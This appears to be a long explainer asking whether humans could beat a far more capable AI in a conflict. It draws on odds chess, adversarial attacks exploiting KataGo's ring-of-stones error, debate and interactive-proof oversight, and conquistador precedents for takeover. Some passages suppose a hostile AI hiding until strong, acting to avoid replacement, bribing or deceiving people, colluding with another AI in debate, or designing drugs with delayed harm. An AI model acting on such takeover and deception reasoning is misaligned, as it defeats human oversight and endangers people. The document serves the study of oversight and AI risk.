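Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives reasons why these results may overstate the programs' strength. People who win consistently tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while those who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's speed and play faster than they would against a person. A commenter added that people probably resign too early, because the games are unrated and the program always accepts a rematch. In one rating range, a single user who had played more than a thousand games distorted the results. By the post's own guess, these effects inflate its estimates of Leela's strength by a couple of hundred points.

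A prize gives people a reason to try harder but also to cheat, and someone who secretly consulted another program would make Leela look weaker.

In a discussion of the 2026 challenge, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued that blitz proves very little because everyone makes silly errors at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that with long games it is much harder to persuade titled players to play for small prizes, and harder to detect cheating. He accepted that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred points in long games. Whittington's objection is fair as a point about how well people can play with an extra queen, but it matters less for judging how well they would do in a conflict that left them little time to think.

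### From the chessboard to a real conflict

Chess players with extra material do best when they simplify the position. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played only about 15 normal games of chess, beat the chess engine Leela within about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once a few more pieces were gone, Leela had so few moves that he could check whether each one was dangerous. In a conflict with an AI, people could try to limit its options by cutting its network connections or stopping it from paying anyone. But they might not know about every computer or person the AI could use, whereas a chess player can see all of the opponent's pieces.

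Leela also had far more practice at odds chess than an AI would have at fighting humanity. It learned from hundreds of thousands of odds games and from records of how people play. An AI could not fight hundreds of thousands of wars to learn how generals react, so in its first war it might be more like Stockfish playing without a queen, with great general skill but no experience of that kind of contest. But it might have practiced persuasion or hacking a great deal before any conflict started. People also improve with practice, as Xiong did after losing on his first day, but in a conflict they could do so only if their early defeats were not final.

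In odds chess, both players know that the game has begun and which pieces are missing, but an AI might be able to prepare in secret and choose when to start. titotal imagines the world's armies combining against an AI that still depends on people for electricity, which assumes that they find out in time. A commenter on his post objected that detecting deception is a contest of intelligence, and that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. This is a strong objection to counting all human resources as available from the start. However, the AI might have to act before it was ready if, for example, it expected its developers to replace it next month.

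Alliances and new technology could change the balance during a conflict in ways that chess does not allow. Suppose a chess player is a queen ahead, with 39 points against 30, but has a rook that could change sides. If it did, the score would become 34 to 35, and the player would be behind. An AI could try to bribe or deceive people who control important resources. People could gain allies too, including other AI systems. A new weapon could make existing ones nearly useless, as if one side's pawns could suddenly move like queens. titotal thinks secrecy, betrayal and new technology all favour the more intelligent side.

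The pace of the conflict would also matter. If an AI had to build factories or wait for biological experiments, people might have months to notice and think, as in a slow chess game. They would have far less time, as in blitz chess, if the AI could win through computer networks in a few hours.

However, the human advantage could be far larger than any handicap in these experiments. An extra queen gives a player only 1.3 times as much material as the opponent. titotal doubts that 30 percent more people would be nearly enough in a war, since generals have often won when heavily outnumbered. But an AI confined to one data centre would face billions of people who controlled its electricity supply, and if it could not affect anything outside its computer, it would be as helpless as a chess player with only a king. titotal also points out that intelligence would do little to stop a missile already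 on its way to the building.

Nobody has measured how many material resources an AI would need to have a realistic chance against humans. Humans would also start a conflict with a smaller advantage if they had already let AI systems run their power stations, factories and weapons.

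## Can a weak player beat a superhuman one through its systematic mistakes?

Researchers found that a weak player could beat one of the strongest Go programs, without any extra stones, by repeatedly drawing it into the same mistake.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

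### An attacker trained against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. They trained an attacking program only in games against KataGo, and KataGo did not learn from these games. When the attacker looked ahead, it used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

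The attacker began by playing at random, and it would have learned little about how to win by losing every game. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, which were available because the program's developers publish its whole training history. Once the attacker was winning more than half its games, they moved it to a stronger version. In the later stages, they also let KataGo search further ahead.

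The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without any search, passed when it estimated that it was ahead by about 134 points on average. The attacker then passed too and won by about 86 points. The researchers had switched off KataGo's human-style settings and used rules it had trained under, which counts against some people's suspicion that it was only following the human custom of agreeing on which stones are dead before counting. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

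They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program. It found a different weakness, which also worked against the original KataGo.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches more than about 128 positions. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. More search seems to help KataGo, but searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. When the researchers had KataGo search a billion positions in each of five situations from games it had lost, it still chose a losing move every time.

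The attacker was bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, on a public server. Elo ratings cannot represent the resulting cycle, in which novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats novices.

### The cyclic-group error

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones. The attacker first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it.

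In one game, the attacker set up the small group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move at any time until move 189. The team's Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

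David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested an explanation. The network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties might then look as safe as a group with six or nine.

Wang and colleagues broke such a ring by changing the colour of a single stone, which hardly affected the real state of the game. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. This is good evidence that the ring misleads the network, but it doesn't prove that double counting is the reason.

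### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

Pelrine even beat the KGS program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional who received that handicap would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. KataGo lost despite having that large advantage and greater general skill than Pelrine.

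KataGo outmatched human players before this research, but afterwards an expert who knew about the rings could expect to beat it. Learning this one fact about KataGo was enough, without the expert becoming much better at Go in general.

### Attempts to repair the error

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo unless KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of its games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

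Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's training on ring positions, which its developers had continued and expanded. The second was a program that went through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to resist. The third was a Go program the researchers built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against all three.

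| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings, although the rings had different shapes. People found the shapes almost equally difficult, but the programs did not carry over what they had learned from one to another. The result for the vision transformer suggests that the type of network does not cause this weakness. However, that program was only about as good as top human players, and its attacker had more training than it did. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how dangerous a ring can be.

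Another attacker exploited a weakness that did not involve rings. It beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more positions.

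Each repair worked against the attack it was designed for. After the developers added positions from two of these attackers to KataGo's training, one attacker's win rate fell from 65 percent to 3 percent and the other's from 91 percent to zero.

The most recent KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. The developers started releasing larger networks that month, and the results do not show whether those have the same weakness. Researchers have also looked for easier ways to find such errors. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does not need to train an attacker before searching for situations that a program handles badly.

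### Fortresses in chess

Chess programs systematically misjudge fortresses, but this usually helps their opponents much less. A fortress is a position in which the side with less material cannot be forced back, so the other side's extra pieces achieve nothing. In an example from *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, White can move the rooks around forever, but Black does not have to capture them and can keep moving the king. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as a win for White until its search gets close enough to the draw under the 50-move rule, and Leela does no better.

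A commenter explains why Stockfish still mishandles fortresses. Its developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games between versions of the program. Fortresses are rare, and recognising them has not won enough of those games to justify more complicated code. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a slightly weaker Stockfish that handled them correctly.

The post concludes that a program can beat every human at chess without understanding every position better than humans do. Similarly, it argues that an AI better than people at everything except a particular set of puzzles could probably still take over the world.

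Knowing about fortresses rarely helps a weak player against Stockfish, which will usually have won long before the player can reach one. Even then, a fortress would only save a draw. KataGo's mistake is much more serious because the attacker can create a ring of stones in almost every game, and capturing it decides the result. So being worse than people at something would be harmless to an AI only if they could not make the conflict depend on it.

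### The public games against OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. The program had just beaten the world champions, OG, in two consecutive games (OpenAI, 2019). PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot* reports that the company wanted to see whether the public could find exploits.

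Over four days, the program won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The human players gave up before the end in 3,140 of those wins, Jeffrey reports in *OpenAI's Dota 2 agents display their dominance over mere mortals*. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 15,019 people took part and that about 459 games passed before a human team won. GamesBeat counted only 115 players who were ever on a winning team.

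Four teams accounted for at least 19 of the 42 human wins. One won ten games, and the other three each won three in a row. These teams may have found tactics that worked repeatedly, or they may just have been much better than the rest. The totals alone don't show which, although the earlier study of cycles in real games reports that people found exploits in OpenAI Five.

Playing many games greatly improved people's chances of winning at least once. The average team had a 0.6 percent chance of winning any one game. If each game were independent and had that same chance, people would have had about a 44 percent chance of winning at least one game in a hundred.

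People had done better in 2018. OpenAI reported that they won a game in one match after the audience deliberately picked bad characters for the program, and that two professional teams beat it later that year without such help. The teams' wins did not guarantee that people could beat the stronger version that appeared the following spring.

### What the weaker side needed

The attacker that beat KataGo played about a million training games. It could lose nearly all of the early ones with no consequence except the computing time used. Pelrine needed far fewer games only because the attacker had already found the trick.

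KataGo also stayed the same while the attacker learned. Even small differences between versions affect how well an attack works. After the attacker trained against the repaired KataGo, its win rate against the unrepaired version dropped from 97 percent to 56 percent.

The researchers needed to run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but they did not need to see its weights. They also had older, weaker versions to train against. However, an attack can carry over to other programs. With no practice against them, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both of which the best human players almost never beat. People who learned the attack did much better and have used it to beat several other leading programs. People might therefore find a weakness in one AI system by studying another that learned in a similar way.

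Finally, people needed a machine to discover the error. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited this weakness in the three years before the attacker did, even though the trick is easy to understand once explained.

### One contest against an opponent that learns

Tseng and colleagues draw a pessimistic lesson for AI developers. Go should be an easy domain in which to make a program reliable, because the rules allow only a limited number of moves, the programs are far better than people, and they train against an opponent that is trying to beat them. If they still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid, a system that acts in the open world will probably make some too. This gives people facing a hostile AI a reason for hope, because an AI that performs far better than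 they do on average can still have a fatal weakness.

People can only exploit an AI's weakness if they find it in time. Suppose they have a thousand ideas for tricking the AI and only one works. With a copy of the AI that doesn't change, they can test every idea and use the one that works. They will probably fail if they have only one contest and no chance to practise, because they have to guess which idea to use.

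An opponent that learns would make this even harder. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so an AI that survived the first use of a trick might fix the problem quickly. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending a program this way, by updating it while it is being attacked. But none of the repairs they tested stopped a newly trained attacker. The extra training needed to attack the May 2024 version of KataGo took 293 days of work for one graphics processor, which 300 processors could in principle do in about a day. People could keep up only if they could get a copy of each new version.

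Humans are most likely to have test copies of an AI before a conflict with it begins. Its developers can run a copy as often as they like, keep it from changing, and train other machines to look for its mistakes. This preparation would help much less if the AI later changed itself, or if the weakness appeared only in situations the developers could not reproduce, such as a war or an election.

An AI could also exploit people's systematic mistakes, as the odds versions of Leela did in chess. Retraining a program takes computing time, but teaching billions of people to stop making a common mistake could take years.

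## Can the weaker side check what it could not have found?

In the Go experiments, a machine discovered how to beat KataGo, and people could then confirm that the trick worked by playing it. People in a conflict with a hostile AI might get similar help from other AI systems much more capable than they are. But they might not know which of those systems to trust, so they would need a way to check advice they could not have thought of themselves.

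### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person who tries dividing by each prime number (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, without needing to trust whoever supplied it.

The gap is much wider for larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, but nobody has proved it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about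 how slow the search for solutions must be. If the disproof is correct, finding solutions is easier than most experts assumed, though it could still be much harder than checking them.

Claims that something does not exist are often harder to check than claims that it does. If an adviser finds a 900-kilometre route through 20 cities, anyone can check its length by adding up the distances. The adviser may have no such simple way to show that no shorter route exists. People in a conflict with an AI would need to check many claims like this, such as that a program has no hidden flaw or that the AI has no other copies.

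### How to question an adviser who knows everything

An interactive proof lets someone check certain claims they could not have worked out themselves. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier does not trust the prover, and chooses the questions partly at random so that the prover cannot prepare false answers to them all.

In a blind tasting, someone who cannot tell two wines apart can still test a friend who claims to be able to, by secretly tossing a coin to decide which wine to pour. A friend who can taste the difference will always be right, but one who can't will be right only half the time.

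In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson applied the same idea to networks of points joined by lines. Two networks have the same structure if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can show that they match by giving the relabelling. To show directly that they differ, the prover might have to rule out every relabelling, and 20 points have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible relabellings. Instead, the verifier can repeat the following steps.

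1. Toss a coin in secret to choose network A or network B.
2. Shuffle the labels of the chosen network at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which network it came from, and reject the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the networks differ in structure, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover who can try every relabelling will always identify which. If they have the same structure, the copy contains no information about the coin, so even an infinitely intelligent prover can only guess. The chance that a false claim survives *k* rounds is (1/2)^k, which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about 1 in a million after 20. As in matching pennies, the protection disappears if the prover can see the coin.

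Adi Shamir's 1990 theorem, IP = PSPACE, implies that such questioning lets a limited verifier check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. This holds even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is working out who wins from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. A beginner with an ordinary computer could therefore confirm a prover's claim that the first player wins, without learning the winning moves.

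Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had developed for checking enormous sums. Suppose the prover claims to know the total of a formula's values over all 2^100 combinations of 100 yes-or-no choices. The verifier asks for a polynomial that shows how the total depends on the first choice alone, and checks that its values at 0 ("no") and 1 ("yes") add up to the claimed total. The verifier then replaces the first choice with a random number and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there by repeating the process with the second choice. After 100 rounds no choices remain, and the verifier can calculate the final value directly.

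A prover who lied about the total must give a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one would add up to the true total. If the polynomials have degree at most 10, a false one agrees with the true one at no more than 10 values. If the verifier picks at random from a billion numbers, the prover has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of escaping detection in that round. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false value in the next round. Over 100 rounds, the chance of escaping detection is at most about 1 in a million.

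The theorem applies only to questions that have an exact formal statement, unlike "Will this treaty keep the peace?" It also assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, whereas a real AI might be far more capable than people and still be unable to add up 2^100 terms. Finally, the prover has to take part. Interactive proofs could help people use an adviser they do not trust, but people could not use them to uncover a hostile AI's plans, because it has no reason to submit those plans for questioning.

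### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check a proof without questioning anyone if its author writes it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. They still have to trust the checking program and make sure the formal statement of the theorem means what it should, but they do not have to follow the proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated solutions to ten old problems in mathematics and computer science. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs, with none of the "sorry" placeholders that mark unproved steps. OpenAI employees helped write the Lean versions, and the company took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

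A much larger release on 6 October, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was less thoroughly checked. It consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Only about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

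News reports disagree about how much outside support the results had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes them as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. It also reports that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the claims about famous problems, and that confirmation can take months or years. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

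Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, since it had tried about 4,000 problems. A record of failures would help mathematicians decide how far to trust an unchecked manuscript. It would matter much less for a theorem with a Lean proof, because the model's other failures don't affect whether that proof is valid.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

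A Lean proof does not necessarily show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem was that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the right answer is 1. When they asked the chatbot to translate this argument into Lean, it instead wrote a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, although the original argument was wrong.

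They found a similar mismatch in a more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the theorem is true without knowing whether the paper's explanation is right.

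Some of the October papers are also very hard to read. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. OpenAI later claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists tried to verify the proof.

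People can often use a result without understanding it. If an AI proved that a cipher was easy to break, a government could stop using that cipher. It could also run a program written by an AI it did not trust, provided that the program came with a checked proof that it met its specification. As with ciphers, the proof would not cover leaks such as timing. But people who know only that a result is true may not see what else the same idea makes possible, so the government might replace its broken cipher with another that had the same weakness.

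### Advice from liars at the chessboard

Most advice in a conflict would not come with a formal proof. In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong began testing whether a weak chess player could use advice from stronger players when some of them were lying. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a player called Alex A faced the chess program Komodo 12 with three advisers, one who was honest and two who wanted him to lose. Another person assigned the roles at random and told the advisers privately, so Alex did not know which adviser was honest.

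Counting votes would not help, since the two liars could agree on a bad move and outvote the honest adviser. Choosing an adviser at random would be nearly as bad, because Alex, like RandomBlue, would risk picking a losing move at every critical turn. So he had to judge the reasons the advisers gave.

A chess player can easily test some of an adviser's reasons. If the adviser says that a move wins a rook in two turns, the player can work through the possible replies. Long-term plans are much harder to judge, so a sensible dishonest adviser would lie only about those. Honest advice may also sound worse than dishonest advice. An adviser who recommended AlphaZero's roundabout bishop move would have had trouble persuading a beginner to prefer it to the natural one.

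A player can gradually learn whom to trust from how earlier advice turned out, but a liar can give good advice for 30 moves and then recommend the blunder that loses the game. A single game also cannot show how often a player in Alex's position would identify the honest adviser. The human advisers were also much less capable than the AI systems they stood in for.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

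Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposing answers before a judge, who could be a person or a weaker AI. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. If the judge usually chose the true answer, developers could also train the AI systems to be honest by rewarding them for winning debates.

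A debate can greatly reduce the judge's work when the dispute is about a calculation. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks each for the result after step 512. If they agree on it, their dispute is about the second half, and if not, it is about the first. Each such question halves the steps in dispute, so after ten questions only one step is left, and the judge can check it alone. Ordinary arguments can rarely be divided so neatly. A dishonest debater may also be able to build an argument so complicated that the honest one knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step.

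*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement.

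| Judge | What the judge heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people, from 38 correct answers out of 92 to 53, was statistically significant, but 53 is not clearly better than the 46 expected from guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that it reliably leads people to the truth. Combining people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they made only about a quarter of the judgments.

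Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, got much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse, but the drop could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments on programming problems and logic puzzles for which the right answers could be established. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with a proposer arguing alone, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

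The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. For example, a critic could supply an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could work through that one case. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's first statement.

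Weaker judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers work through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but slightly lowered those of two stronger judges.

None of these experiments involved debaters as far above their judges as Stockfish is above a child, and results at smaller gaps are not encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games, including debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate worked best at a given Elo gap, but all four games worked less often as the stronger side improved.

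Debate also depends on the debaters opposing each other. Two copies of a hostile AI might cooperate to make the judge choose the answer that served them both. Current models may be unusually easy to judge, because their developers train them to be truthful and they may argue poorly for falsehoods.

### New drugs and strategic plans

A new drug is close to the checkable cases because doctors can test it without knowing how it works or trusting the AI that designed it. They can give the drug to a random half of a group of patients and a placebo to the rest, then compare the results. If many more of the treated patients recover, doctors have no reason to doubt the benefit just because nobody can follow the explanation of how the drug works.

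A trial is much worse at showing that a drug has no serious side effects. If the drug harmed one patient in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 3,000 people would have about a 74 percent chance of including nobody it harmed. A two-year trial would also miss any harm that started in the fifth year. These gaps are tolerable with ordinary drugs, because nobody chose the side effects. A hostile AI could design a drug whose harm appeared after the trial ended, so a successful trial would be weaker evidence that a drug from such an AI was safe. Trials also take time, which people might not have during a conflict.

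A strategic plan is even harder to check. Generals can check whether it provides enough fuel and whether a bridge will carry the tanks, and a critic can point out mistakes on these points. But the plan's success depends on how the enemy reacts, and nobody can carry it out a thousand times to compare it with another plan. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could break such judgments into smaller claims that a judge can assess, but they have not tested this. Even if every small claim were true, the plan could fail because of something nobody thought to mention.

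People can test some plans much as they test drugs, by starting on a small scale and stopping if the results are bad. A city could try an AI's new traffic system in one district before installing it everywhere. People usually can't test a surrender of weapons or an attack on another country this way, and a hostile adviser could behave well throughout a small trial so that people would adopt the full plan.

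People could refuse all advice they could not check. This would protect them from many lies, but they would also reject good strategies that they did not recognise as effective. An AI opponent that understood those strategies could use them without convincing anyone.

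## What do conquests, wars and other species show?

Nobody can test how a conflict between humanity and a far more capable AI would go, so both sides of the dispute look for precedents. Some cite the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec empire. Others cite the American defeat in Vietnam, or point out that humans control the fate of gorillas but have failed to get rid of rats.

### Five hundred men against an empire

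Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants and ruled an empire of several million. Cortés took the emperor, Montezuma, hostage in his own palace, then marched to the coast to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. When he returned, the inhabitants rose against him and he escaped with heavy losses. In 1521 he came back with a huge army of local allies and captured the city.

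In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) compares this conquest with two others from the same period.

| Commander | His own soldiers | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | about 500, later 1,000 | Aztec empire | captured the capital |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | seized the emperor; Spain had full control by 1572 |
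| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | usually about 1,000 | richer states around the Indian Ocean | seized strategic ports |

In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey. The newcomer can defeat its rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. The conquistadors were never stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo argues that an AI that starts in one laboratory would not have to be either, so it would not need godlike technology to take over.

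Steel, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but Kokotajlo doesn't think technology fully explains the conquests. The Spaniards mostly fought with swords because their guns took about two minutes to reload. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they knew the country much better than Cortés did. He guesses that they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the conquistadors had gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy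 Cortés.

The 500 warriors in the thought experiment might have failed for another reason. They would have belonged to one of the region's rival peoples, and the others would have had old reasons to distrust them, while outsiders could ally with anyone. If that is the reason, Cortés's advantage came from being an outsider and not from his cunning.

### What disease and local armies explain

Some of Kokotajlo's readers objected that he had underrated disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Montezuma's successor before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the emperor and his heir, and the civil war that followed was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Africa is a rough comparison, because Europeans had superior weapons there too, but Africans had long been exposed to many of the same diseases. Europeans conquered most of the continent only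 in the late 19th century, after quinine gave them some protection against malaria.

In response, Kokotajlo added the caveat that his lesson held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of an epidemic. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, so he only had to be stronger at one harbour at a time.

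Disease can weaken an empire's defences by more than the number of survivors suggests. If an epidemic killed 90 percent of an empire of 5 million people, the survivors would still outnumber 500 invaders by 1,000 to 1. But if the dead included most of its commanders and farmers, the empire would lose much more than nine-tenths of its ability to field an army.

Historians also object that most of the conquerors were not Spanish. An archaeologist writing for Oxford University Press (2021) calls the story that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire a "blatant falsehood". Kokotajlo's own figures support this. In the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his army. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in number.

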